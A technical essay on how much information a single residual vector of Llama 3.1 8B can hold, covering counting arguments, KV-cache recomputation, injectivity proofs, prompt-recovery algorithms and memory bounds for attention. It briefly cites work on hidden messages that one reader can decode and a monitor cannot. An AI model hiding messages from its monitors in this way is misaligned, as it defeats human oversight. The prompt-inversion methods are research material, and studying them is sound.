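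At each layer, the entropy rose as the passage got longer and then levelled off. In deeper layers it levelled off later and at a higher value. It stayed below 700 bits throughout, or about a third of a bit for each of the 2,048 dimensions. A crammed vector for the same model carries about three times as much.

Cho and colleagues interpret the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, in which the model discards or distorts further information about the text once a layer's vectors hold a certain amount. This agrees with the view of the residual stream as a channel of limited size. But a plateau doesn't show that the vector is full, and the cramming result for the same model suggests that it isn't. The model may instead have learned to stop adding information that it doesn't need for predicting the next token. Another of their experiments also suggests this. The entropy at the last token fell when the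 prompt contained more worked examples of a task (judging whether a film review was positive), even though the prompt was longer.

The figure of 700 bits is also only a rough estimate. Cho and colleagues' method was accurate on artificial vectors with a known number of random bits, but they tested it only up to 512 bits. The binary code also loses detail. In a compression test, the reconstructed vectors had a cosine similarity of between 0.68 and 0.86 with the originals, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The method therefore measures coarse differences between vectors, and the finer ones it misses could still distinguish one prompt from another.

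## Does the count prove that no vector can represent the full state?

For a text of 1,000 tokens, the full state of Llama 3.1 8B contains as many numbers as 317,125 residual vectors. The pigeonhole principle appears to prove that one vector can't represent them all. If someone puts three letters into two pigeonholes, at least two letters share a hole. In general, any rule that assigns each member of a finite set to a member of a smaller set must assign two of them to the same member.

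Applied to the model, the argument is:

1. A residual vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible settings.
2. The full state for 1,000 tokens has 1.3 billion numbers of 16 bits each, so the number of possible full states is 2 to the power of 20.8 billion.
3. A complete self-representation needs a different vector for every different full state.
4. Therefore no residual vector can be a complete self-representation.

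The number of full states is too high because it includes every conceivable setting of 1.3 billion numbers, and the network can produce only a tiny fraction of these.

For example, the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 has 128,256 entries, so a text of a single token can produce at most 128,256 full states, and 17 bits are enough to tell them apart. But the argument would rule out a complete self-representation even here, because each full state has 787,456 numbers, 192 times as many as a residual vector.

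### How many full states can occur

With fixed weights and exact arithmetic, the tokens determine every activation, so there can't be more full states than there are texts. With V entries in the vocabulary there are Vᵀ texts of T tokens, so

information content ≤ log₂(Vᵀ) = T · log₂ V

Unlike the raw count, this limit is the same whichever activations one includes.

| Tokens | Raw count (bits) | Information content, at most (bits) | Residual vectors with that many bits |
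|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 million | 17 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 20.8 billion | 17,000 | 1 |
| 3,862 | 171 billion | 65,500 | 1 |
| 131,072 | 142 trillion | 2.2 million | 34 |

At full context, the raw count of activations is about 64 million times as large as their information content. 34 residual vectors could specify the 8.9 trillion activations if every bit of the vectors' number format were usable.

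### The break-even length

One vector has enough possible settings to give every text of up to 3,862 tokens its own, a limit that Kuratov and colleagues derived from the number format. Because the text determines the activations, this is also the maximum length at which one vector could represent everything the model computes for any text.

A simple code comes close to that length. Each vocabulary entry gets a 17-bit number, and the numbers for the text are stored one after another in the vector's 65,536 bits. About 3,850 tokens fit, and one of the unused 17-bit numbers can mark the end of the text. A reader can decode the tokens, run Llama on them and obtain all of the more than ten billion activations.

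Llama doesn't use this code to write its vectors. The code shows only that the count allows a complete self-representation of a short text. A recent theorem about injective mappings addresses the separate question of whether a trained model's last residual vector differs for every text. The break-even length assumes that the reader can use every bit of the number format. At the measured capacity of just under 5,000 bits, it would be about 290 arbitrary tokens.

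For texts longer than 3,862 tokens, the pigeonhole argument works with the number of texts in place of the number of conceivable settings. Two texts that differ in any token also differ in their embeddings, which are part of the full state, so there are exactly as many full states as texts. At 3,863 tokens, there are more full states than possible residual vectors, so at least two states must share a vector. At full context, each vector would have to represent an average of 2 to the power of 2.16 million texts. Therefore, no residual vector of Llama 3.1 8B can be a complete self-representation for every text that fits in the model's context.

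### Predictable text

Almost all of those texts are gibberish. If a vector only has to represent the texts that people and models actually write, the break-even point changes, because a good code can give likely texts short descriptions. If a language model assigns a text probability p, arithmetic coding can store the text in about −log₂ p bits, plus a bit or two of overhead for the whole text. *Information Capacity* (2025) uses this to compare models, since a model that predicts the next token better needs fewer bits.

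Shannon estimated how many bits English needs by having people guess the next letter of a text, and the question has been open since. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives his estimate as 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter for a reader who has seen enough of the preceding text. At Llama's average of 3.94 characters per token, this is about 2.4 to 3.9 bits per token instead of 17.

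| Text | Bits per token | Break-even (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tokens | 17.0 | 3,862 |
| English at 1 bit per character | 3.9 | 16,600 |
| English at 0.6 bits per character | 2.4 | 27,700 |
| English at 0.5 bits per character | 2.0 | 33,300 |
| Needed for the full context to fit | 0.5 | 131,072 |

The row for half a bit per character comes from newer measurements with language models. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how many bits four models needed for the next character as they saw more of a text. For web pages, the number was still falling after about 10,000 characters. This may be because each text has overall properties, such as its topic and style, which the model identifies more and more precisely. If so, the researchers argue, less than half a bit per character must remain unpredictable once the model has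 identified them. The models needed more bits for poems than for web pages or Wikipedia articles, and the number for poems seemed to level off.

Lufkin and colleagues also find that more distant text keeps improving prediction at every length they measured. Their formula for the gain from doubling a context of C characters is

gain ∝ C^(−η), with η > 0

so each doubling helps less than the one before, and the bits per character approach a floor whose height is unknown. That floor would have to be at most about 0.13 bits per character for a full context of ordinary English to fit in one vector. Some researchers have conjectured that it is zero. Scheibner and colleagues' results are compatible with that, but the decline they measured is much slower than older data on short texts suggested.

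These longer break-evens hold only for typical texts. A context full of random passwords would still need close to 17 bits per token.

Text that the model has generated can take far fewer bits to specify. If the software always picks the most probable token and the arithmetic is exact, the question determines the whole answer. At most 8,500 bits then specify both a 500-token question and all the activations for an answer of any length. Software that picks tokens at random normally uses a pseudorandom number generator, whose draws all follow from a starting number called the seed. In that case, adding the seed to the description is enough.

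### Recomputing the KV cache

Engineers can use the same redundancy to save memory. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove that the KV cache contains no information beyond the residual vectors, and they propose a method called KV-Direct for discarding most of it. A layer computes the key and value at position p from the residual vector h that enters the layer there:

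key = Rₚ · Wₖ · norm(h)

value = Wᵥ · norm(h)

Here norm is the rescaling step, Wₖ and Wᵥ are weight matrices, and Rₚ is a rotation that encodes the position p and depends only on p. Anyone with h, p and the weights can therefore recompute the key and value.

Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. They recorded the residual vector entering each layer, recomputed the keys and values from it and compared them with the cache. They matched exactly in every layer with ordinary attention. All six models also generated the same 30 tokens whether the software used the cache or reprocessed the whole text at every step.

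The exception was Gemma 3 4B, in which 29 of the 34 layers let a token attend only to a recent window of text. In these layers, the rotation depends on the position within the window, so the recomputed values were right but the keys were wrong. Without its cache, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 49 to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. The text still determines the correct keys, since it also determines the position within the window, but the method failed to recompute them.

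KV-Direct saves one residual vector for each token and discards the token's keys and values. In Gemma 3 4B, the vector takes 5 KB, while the keys and values for all layers take 136 KB. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B gives 8 KB instead of 128 KB.

KV-Direct needs a residual vector for every token, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 of them. This is not evidence that one vector holds the full state. The zero-error test used a different vector for each layer, so it also doesn't support the claim that one vector per token serves all the layers. Saving all 34 would take 170 KB per token in Gemma, which is more than the cache takes.

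A single vector saved at layer 10 directly gives only the keys and values of the layer that reads it. To get those of layer 20, the software has to run the layers in between, including their attention to all earlier positions. The formulas give no way to compute the keys and values below layer 10 from that vector. One saved vector can serve every layer only if it comes from the bottom of the network, where it is the token's embedding. Saving that 5 KB vector is unnecessary, because the token's number in the vocabulary identifies it. This leaves only the determinism argument, which amounts to keeping the text and running the model again.

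Running the model again is also slower than the main timing from Qasim and colleagues suggests. They report that recomputing keys and values for 500 tokens takes only 0.2 to 0.3 times as long as reading them from memory. Their formula for recomputation covers the matrix multiplications at one layer, starting from a vector already available at that layer. When the models had to reprocess the whole text, generating 30 tokens took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long as with the cache.

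### What the tokens do not determine

The limit of T · log₂ V bits assumes exact arithmetic, an input made only of tokens, and a network that nobody interferes with. Real systems can break each of these conditions. (Random sampling doesn't, because the token that the software draws becomes part of the text.)

**Rounding.** Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change their sum, as happened in free generation from crammed vectors. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different results. GPU software chooses the order partly based on how many requests it is processing together. The forward pass is deterministic in the sense that an identical set of requests always produces identical numbers. But a user's prompt usually shares the GPU with a varying number of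 other people's prompts. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can therefore produce different tokens alone than in a batch, even when the software always picks the most probable token.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models, including the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In one example, the next-word probabilities were 50 per cent for "know" and 44 per cent for "have" in one run, but "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in another. Across the twelve settings, Llama's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points in a common 16-bit format and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

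Rounding also explains an apparent conflict over the KV cache. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with and without the cache for three models and found that the texts diverged in all 31,500 pairs of runs. In a separate test in 32-bit arithmetic, no token changed. Qasim and colleagues' proof guarantees zero error only if both calculations carry out their operations in the same order, and their generation test covered 30 tokens on one type of computer. Chodavarapu and Xu generated up to 128 tokens for each of 700 mathematics problems on a different machine. Their largest differences are a poor measure of rounding error, though, because they come from comparing runs whose tokens already differed.

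Rounding adds little information, because the hardware, software and batch determine the order of additions. Naming one of Yuan and colleagues' twelve settings takes less than four bits. If the batch size changes at every step and can be up to 256, recording it takes eight bits per step, about half as many as an arbitrary token. Without this record, rerunning the text gives activations that are usually close to the originals but not identical, and a complete self-representation requires identical ones.

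**Continuous inputs.** Llama 3.1 8B takes only text, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also describes experimental versions for images and speech. A separate network turns an image into vectors, which extra attention layers feed into the language model. For speech, an adapter produces vectors that enter the model in place of token embeddings. These vectors don't have to match any entry in the vocabulary, so the text alone no longer determines the activations.

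The determinism argument still applies if the image or recording counts as part of the input, but the limit rises. An uncompressed 1,000 by 1,000 pixel picture at 24 bits per pixel has 24 million bits, more than ten times as many as the longest text that Llama can process. The crammed vectors in Kuratov and colleagues' experiments are another input of this kind. If every input position could hold an arbitrary 65,536-bit vector, one residual vector could represent the processing of only one position, down from the break-even of 3,862 tokens for text.

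Researchers can also change activations while the network is running. Qasim and colleagues gave a small model a prompt about the language people speak in France, then replaced its residual vectors at one layer with those from a prompt about the capital of Australia. The model's output was "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as for the second prompt, whichever layer they chose.

They conclude that the residual vectors at any one layer are the complete state of the computation. That is true for the next token, but for the token after it, the layers below the replacement would again read the keys and values of the prompt about France.

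After such a replacement, someone who recovers the original prompt and reruns it will get the wrong activations. A complete self-representation would also have to record the intervention, which can add as many as 65,536 bits for a single replaced residual vector. Interventions are also useful for testing what models can report about themselves, because the text contains no evidence of the change.

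### Decoding with the weights

The definition of a complete self-representation gives the reader access to the weights, and the prompt code depends on that access. The vector couldn't include the weights, because at 16 bits each, Llama's weights take up about two million times as many bits as one residual vector holds.

Even if the weights supply most of the information needed to reconstruct the full state, the vector can still represent that state, because every compressed description relies on something the reader already has. A list of the moves in a chess game determines every position on the board for someone who knows the rules. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a small language model improves its answers by asking a stronger one yes-or-no questions. Ten bits or fewer closed 23 to 72 per cent of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks,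 because the small model's weights already contained most of the information it needed.

Llama can use its weights without needing to represent them. Every layer multiplies vectors by its weights, but no activation has to contain a list of their values, just as a calculator can multiply without storing a description of its circuits as a number.

Another objection is that a vector inside the model is part of the full state, so a complete self-representation would have to contain a representation of itself, and so on without end. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* accepts that no finite system can contain itself as a proper part, but argues that it can contain an algorithmic description from which it can simulate itself. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, proves a version of this for any deterministic system that can carry out every possible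 computation. The proof uses a theorem that guarantees a program n with

φₙ(x) = n for every input x

where φₙ(x) is the output of program n. Whatever its input, this program prints its own complete description.

A single forward pass has a fixed number of steps and can't carry out every possible computation, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The prompt code avoids the regress more simply because it lists only the tokens. Running the model on them again produces every activation, including the vector that holds the code.

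Svozil also shows that self-inspection has limits if every measurement changes what it measures. Similarly, writing a self-representation into the residual stream would change the activations in later layers. But the tokens would determine those changes too, so the number of full states wouldn't increase.

*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* adds a distinction that goes back to John von Neumann. A system can contain a complete description of itself if it received that description from outside, but in general it can't obtain one by inspecting itself. A prompt comes from outside, since the model receives the text and doesn't have to infer it from its activations. The input doesn't include a description of the model's weights, though.

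Even with a complete description of its full state, a model may need a long calculation to answer questions about its own behaviour. For a text at the break-even length, a vector that stores the prompt does not explicitly record any attention weights. Finding which token a head in layer 20 attended to would require running the first 19 layers and part of the 20th. Recovering the full state would take roughly 60 trillion arithmetic operations, and if the vector is at the output of the last layer, there are no later layers to perform any of them.

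## Do trained models keep everything in their last vector?

Llama's number format allows enough different vectors for every short prompt to have its own last vector, but a trained model might not give each prompt a different one. Several parts of a transformer discard information when they act on arbitrary vectors. Normalization gives practically the same result for a vector and for twice that vector. Attention adds up value vectors, and different sets of them can have the same sum. Two different prompts might therefore sometimes end in the same last vector.

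Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost never happens if the network calculates with exact real numbers. The last vector here is the one that the last layer produces at the last position. The mapping from prompts to last vectors is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output:

if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

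Here s and s′ are prompts, θ is the list of the model's weights, and r is the last vector. This holds with probability one for a decoder-only transformer with randomly initialized weights after any finite number of training steps.

Because the prompt determines every activation, the last vector would then be a complete self-representation for any text that fits in the context.

### Why almost no weights produce a collision

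A collision is a pair of different prompts with the same last vector. Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and work out which weights would make them collide, rather than searching a given model for colliding prompts.

1. The last vector is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near any point it equals a power series (a polynomial with infinitely many terms). This is true of each operation in the network, including the exponentials in softmax and the square root in normalization, and combining such functions gives another one.
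2. The squared distance between the two last vectors, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², is therefore real-analytic too, and it is zero exactly where the prompts collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Such a set has no volume, just as a thin curve on a sheet of paper has no area.
3. A single choice of weights without a collision rules out "zero everywhere". If the prompts have different last tokens, one can switch off all the layers, so that the last vector is just the embedding, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts first differ earlier on, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that place and copies the token there.
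4. Random starting weights fall into a set of measure zero with probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so all their collision sets together still have measure zero.
5. One step of training moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error that training reduces and η is the step size. Except on another set of measure zero, this step is locally reversible. It can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume, so the probability of landing on a collision stays zero.

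Step 1 excludes functions with a sharp corner, such as the ReLU function of older networks. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including Llama 3, and found that all use smooth functions that meet the condition. An engineer could still create a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The argument only requires that training not destroy the injectivity that the random weights already had. A freshly initialized network that predicts nothing useful is just as injective as Llama, so the theorem is no evidence that models learn to preserve their prompts or that they use what they preserve.

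### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, Python code on GitHub and two collections of mostly web text, and compared the last-position vectors of every pair, about five billion pairs per model. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than a millionth apart, and found no collision in any layer they examined. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last. The closest prompts they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end.

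For a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. These are still very small samples, since two-token prompts in Llama's vocabulary alone form more than 10²⁰ pairs.

They also found no collisions after rounding the models' weights to 8 or 4 bits. But rounding the weights only produces a slightly different network, whose residual vectors can still take finely graded values. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the vectors themselves. He ran up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts through Llama 3 and Qwen models and counted a collision only if two vectors matched in every bit. He found none at the usual 16 bits per number or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had 1,713 colliding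 pairs, most in the deeper layers.

These collisions probably come from the way von Strauss rounded the activations. He divided the range up to the largest activation in a layer into about 16 equal steps, so a few very large numbers can force most of the others onto the same level. He notes that this makes the steps coarser than necessary. The pigeonhole principle doesn't explain the collisions, because a vector of 4,096 numbers with 4 bits each has 16,384 bits, and 17 bits are enough to tell 100,000 prompts apart.

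He also proves how much error a set of vectors can tolerate. If the closest two are a distance m apart, any errors smaller than m/2 leave all the vectors distinct, while larger ones could move both to the point halfway between them. Rounding d numbers with a step size of δ shifts a vector by at most √d · δ/2, so rounding is safe if

δ < m / √d

For Llama 3.1 8B, √d is 64, so the step size must be less than 1/64 of the smallest distance to guarantee that no two prompts merge.

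### Real numbers and 16-bit numbers

The theorem is consistent with the pigeonhole argument, which shows that some prompts of more than 3,862 tokens must share a last vector in Llama 3.1 8B. The theorem concerns vectors of real numbers, and the pigeonhole argument doesn't apply to those because a single real number has infinitely many digits, enough to encode every text ever written.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) derives the limit for finite precision. If inputs consist of m vectors of width d, none of the vectors can be longer than r, and the network can't distinguish points closer together than ε, the number of inputs it can tell apart is at most

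(1 + 2r/ε)^(d·m)

For one vector, m is 1. The result is finite for every ε above zero but grows without limit as ε approaches zero, the case the theorem describes.

Rounding can also make an event with probability zero possible. Two random real numbers between 0 and 1 differ with probability one, but rounded to two decimal places they match about once in a hundred tries. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee distinct vectors for short prompts in a real model either. It also doesn't fully cover real training, where software rounds the weights at every step and often caps the size of the updates. Von Strauss lists both practices as outside the scope of such proofs.

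For short prompts, the evidence that last vectors are distinct comes from the searches. For long prompts, collisions certainly exist, but sampling would have almost no chance of finding them. If last vectors were spread evenly over the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible settings, even comparing billions of pairs would almost certainly not turn up a match.

Some prompts, however, have last vectors far closer together than an even spread would suggest. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of prompts in which one repeats the final token once more than the other. Attention takes weighted averages, and the average of 51 identical values is the same as the average of 50, so only information about position distinguishes the two prompts. If that information fades with distance, the last vectors become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer. In exact arithmetic the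 vectors may never become equal, which is all injectivity requires, but at some length the gap becomes too small for the number format to resolve.

In Gemma 7B, the last vectors converged early. When the researchers asked the model to count the ones in a string, adding another "1" to a string of about 50 changed the last vector by about the smallest difference the number format could express. Varied digits slowed the convergence, and in a related copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) confirms the effect for softmax and describes an alternative that can keep such vectors distinct as the text grows.

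Last vectors are better separated for ordinary text. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between them rose as short prompts got longer, then levelled off. Von Strauss found that distances between nearest neighbours, adjusted for the overall size of the vectors, were fairly stable from 16 to 512 tokens. But he also divided the distance between two vectors by the number of positions at which their prompts differ, and in the hardest cases this ratio shrank as the context grew. He concludes that each changed token moves the vector less in a long prompt.

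Part of this decline comes from the measure itself. Von Strauss picked the pairs at random, and two unrelated 512-token texts differ at almost every position, so the divisor is about 32 times as large as for 16-token texts. The ratio would fall even if the distances stayed the same. Changing one token in otherwise identical prompts of different lengths would be a more direct test.

### Recovering a prompt from its vectors

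If every prompt has its own vector, it should be possible to work backwards from the vector to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues offer an algorithm called SIPIT that recovers prompts exactly, but it starts from much more than the last vector. It needs the residual vectors at every position of one layer. Since the vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, SIPIT can find the tokens one at a time:

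1. For the first position, it picks a candidate token, runs the model on it up to the chosen layer and compares the result with the observed vector.
2. If the two don't match, it tries another candidate. If they match, it accepts the token.
3. It moves to the next position, puts the accepted tokens in front of each new candidate and repeats the search until it reaches the end of the text.

For T tokens and a vocabulary of V entries, this takes at most T · V trials. To reduce the number of trials, SIPIT adjusts a vector freely until it produces roughly the right result, then tries the tokens whose embeddings are closest to that vector first. On Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered all 50 ten-token test prompts without error. It tried about 270 tokens at each position, or about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary, and took an average of nine minutes per prompt.

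With only the last vector, a plain search can't check its guess for the first token until it has guessed the whole prompt, so it would have to try up to Vᵀ complete prompts. For ten tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 10⁵¹ prompts, compared with at most 1.3 million trials for SIPIT. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work.

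SIPIT's success is therefore weak evidence of how much one vector can hold. The algorithm receives a new 65,536-bit vector for each token, and a token takes at most 17 bits to specify.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used the vectors at every position, this time from the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method adjusts a free vector for each position until it reproduces the observed one, and only then looks for a matching token among its nearest neighbours. On ten-token prompts from the web, the share recovered without any error depended on the effort:

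| Method | Adjustment steps per token | Candidates per token | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| High accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the improvement to the larger number of candidates. But the rate had already reached about 84 per cent with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, so the extra steps probably account for a good part of it. The last setting also lets the method test up to a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary at each position. On a sample of 100 of these prompts, SIPIT recovered all 100 and was 27 to 47 times as fast. The vectors contained the same information in every case, so the recovery rates differed because of the methods used to read them.

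### Reading the last position alone

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the text of a passage from the single residual vector at its last position. They trained a small network to translate that vector into a form that a second language model could read, and the second model then wrote out its best reconstruction. They used 640,000 Wikipedia passages for training and tested the system on passages it had not seen.

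For passages of 16 tokens, the system recovered about half of the words. The overlap in single words, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 with vectors from layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. The best result was 0.64, for Gemma 7B. In Llama, accuracy fell from about 0.60 for eight tokens to 0.36 for 64. The system recovered the general topic much better than the wording. From one vector, it reconstructed a list of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards as a list for the 80th, with 14 films instead of 18.

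Lack of space can't be the reason, because sixteen tokens take at most 272 bits and cramming put almost 5,000 bits into a vector of the same width. Using a larger language model as the reader didn't help. With vectors from Mistral 7B, a reader with 72 billion weights scored 0.51 and one with three billion scored 0.52. The results are still only a lower limit, because a different decoder or more training might recover more.

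In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues recovered the most text from around layers 10 to 15, whereas the smallest distance between any two vectors in Nikolaou and colleagues' test was greatest after layer 32. Some of that increase comes from the vectors getting longer in later layers. Even so, text is evidently not always easier to recover from vectors that are easier to tell apart.

### Usable information

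A vector can identify a computation without making the computation's contents available to a reader. Shannon's measure of information misses this difference because it doesn't account for the work needed to extract the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since someone with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but they are almost useless to an analyst who can't break the code.

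Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a reader. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. The usable information that X provides about Y is

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y, given X)

where each H is the average number of bits needed to specify Y with the best rule in 𝒱, first without X and then with it. If 𝒱 contains every possible rule, the result is Shannon's ordinary measure. The information gain in the cramming experiments has the same form, with one particular language model as the only reader.

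Suppose we want to tell from the last vector whether the prompt contains an even number of commas, and both answers are equally likely. If the vector identifies the prompt, it has one bit of Shannon information about the answer. For a reader whose best rule does no better than guessing, the usable information is zero. If the best rule is right 90 per cent of the time and gives each of its answers a probability of 90 per cent, the usable information is 0.53 bits.

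Processing can never increase Shannon information about something, but it can increase usable information, as deciphering a message does. The prompt "What is 17 times 23?" already determines the answer, 391, so a model's layers add no Shannon information about it. They can, however, turn the prompt into a vector from which a simple rule can extract the answer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) builds on this measure of usable information to study hidden messages, which one reader can decode and another can't.

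A cryptographic hash function is an extreme example of the difference between identifying data and being able to read it. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often of 256 bits, and engineers design it so that computing the fingerprint is quick but finding a file that matches it is not. A fingerprint lets someone confirm in seconds that they have the right copy of a film, but they can't reconstruct the film from the fingerprint alone. Some files must share a fingerprint, but a good hash function makes them extremely hard to find.

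The last vector can be used like a hash to identify a prompt. Anyone with the model and a short list of candidate prompts can run each one and see which matches. SIPIT works the same way, with the vocabulary as its list at every position. But changing one letter of a hash function's input gives an unrelated output, while adding a few line breaks to code barely changes a transformer's last vector. Zhao and colleagues could also read the topic and many of the words directly from the vector. The last vector therefore reveals more about the prompt than a hash would, but how close it comes to a full copy depends on the reader.

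Within the model, normally only the unembedding matrix uses the vector at the top of the network. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and added to each the same sentence about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog, with the last word missing. Every prompt led to the same next token, "dog", but in Llama 3.1 8B the last vectors were at least 6.2 apart, so each still corresponded to only one passage.

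## Could a model work from one vector instead of its cache?

To generate each new token, Llama 3.1 8B reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from the KV cache. If the last residual vector already identifies the whole prompt, the model might in principle discard the cache and continue from that vector alone. But this memory has to be ready before anyone knows which part of the text will matter next, because a user may follow a long document with a question about any line in it. INDEX is a standard problem in computer science for working out how much such a memory must hold.

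### The INDEX problem

Alice has a list of n bits and sends Bob a single message. Bob then picks a position in the list and has to name the bit there. He can't ask Alice anything, and she doesn't know which position he will pick.

Suppose Alice has four bits and Bob wants the third. If she knew that, she could send just that bit. Since she doesn't, even a three-bit message is too short. Four bits can form 16 lists, but three bits can form only eight messages, so at least two lists must share a message. If 1011 and 1001 share one, Bob will give the same answer for the third bit in both cases, and one will be wrong.

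Allowing Bob some errors doesn't change much. In the usual version he has to be right with a probability of at least two thirds. If Alice's bits are random, each has an entropy of one bit before the message arrives. Afterwards it can have at most H(1/3), the entropy of a choice with probabilities of one third and two thirds, which is 0.92 bits. The bits are independent, so these reductions add up:

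message length ≥ n · (1 − H(1/3)) ≈ 0.08 · n

If Bob has to be right nine times out of ten, the factor is 0.53. Either way, the message grows in proportion to n.

### From INDEX to attention

Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, show that anyone with a compact replacement for the KV cache could use it to solve INDEX. The replacement therefore can't be smaller than INDEX allows. In their paper, n is the number of tokens so far and d is the length of a key or value, which is 128 in Llama 3.1 8B, not the width of the residual stream. The argument concerns a single attention head:

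1. Alice has a table of zeros and ones with n rows and d columns.
2. She and Bob agree in advance on n keys that are nearly perpendicular to one another.
3. Alice feeds n tokens to the attention algorithm. Token i has key i, and its value is row i of her table.
4. She sends Bob the contents of the algorithm's memory.
5. Bob wants an entry in row i. He feeds in one more token, whose query is key i multiplied by a large number C. The score is about C for key i and much lower for every other key.
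6. Softmax gives row i almost all the weight, so the output is almost exactly row i, and Bob reads off the entry he wants.

Haris and Onak set C to 2 · ln n / (1 − 2ε), where ε limits how far the keys may deviate from being perpendicular and of length 1. The weight on Bob's row is then at least n/(n + 1), or 99.9 per cent for 1,000 tokens. Since the table has n·d bits, the memory must grow in proportion to n·d. An ordinary KV cache already grows at this rate, so a better algorithm could only reduce the constant factor. *Visual Autoregressive Transformers Must Use Ω(n²d) Memory* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to transformers that generate images.

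The result also covers any algorithm that approximates attention, as long as it has at least a 90% chance of getting every number in the output right to within a fixed percentage.

### Conditions and exceptions

The keys need enough dimensions for n of them to be nearly perpendicular, so d must be at least of the order of log n. For smaller d, the bound is proportional to d·eᵈ and no longer depends on n. Haris and Onak show that SubGen, an existing algorithm that groups similar keys into clusters, essentially achieves this bound.

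The constants in the proof are too loose to apply directly to Llama. With ε at 0.1, the method for choosing keys requires about 9,200 numbers per key for 1,000 tokens, while Llama's keys have 128. But 128 dimensions can hold more than a billion unit vectors whose pairwise cosine similarities are at most 0.5, and a sharp enough query can pick out any one of 512 such keys. A 512-by-128 table of bits holds 65,536 bits, so in the worst case, 512 tokens in a single head would fill an entire residual vector.

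The bound covers only the worst case. It applies to an algorithm that has to work for every possible sequence of keys and values, and Alice can choose hers freely. Ordinary text may be much easier to compress, and Haris and Onak leave the average case open.

In practice, most attention weights are often close to zero, but Haris and Onak prove that even a guarantee that 99 per cent of the scores are close to zero doesn't lower the bound. In the example with Alice and Bob, almost all the weight is already on one token, and the memory has to work whichever of the n tokens that is. Less memory is needed if the positions of the important tokens are known in advance. If a layer attends only to the last W tokens, as most layers of Gemma 3 4B do, a memory proportional to d·W is enough.

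Less accurate output can also take less memory. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Tight Bounds for Streaming Attention*, limit only the total error of the output vector, not the error of each number in it. They also assume that no key or query is longer than r. Apart from factors that grow very slowly with n, the memory then needs only about

e^(r²) / permitted error

bits, however long the text is. For a range of settings, they prove that no algorithm can do much better unless n itself is smaller than this.

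The exponential makes this less useful than it sounds. *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, a later paper by the same group (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), notes that keys and queries in real models often have lengths of 15 to 20. After the usual division by the square root of 128, the exponent is between 20 and 35. Even e²⁰ is almost 500 million, far more than the number of tokens in any prompt, so the formula doesn't guarantee any saving.

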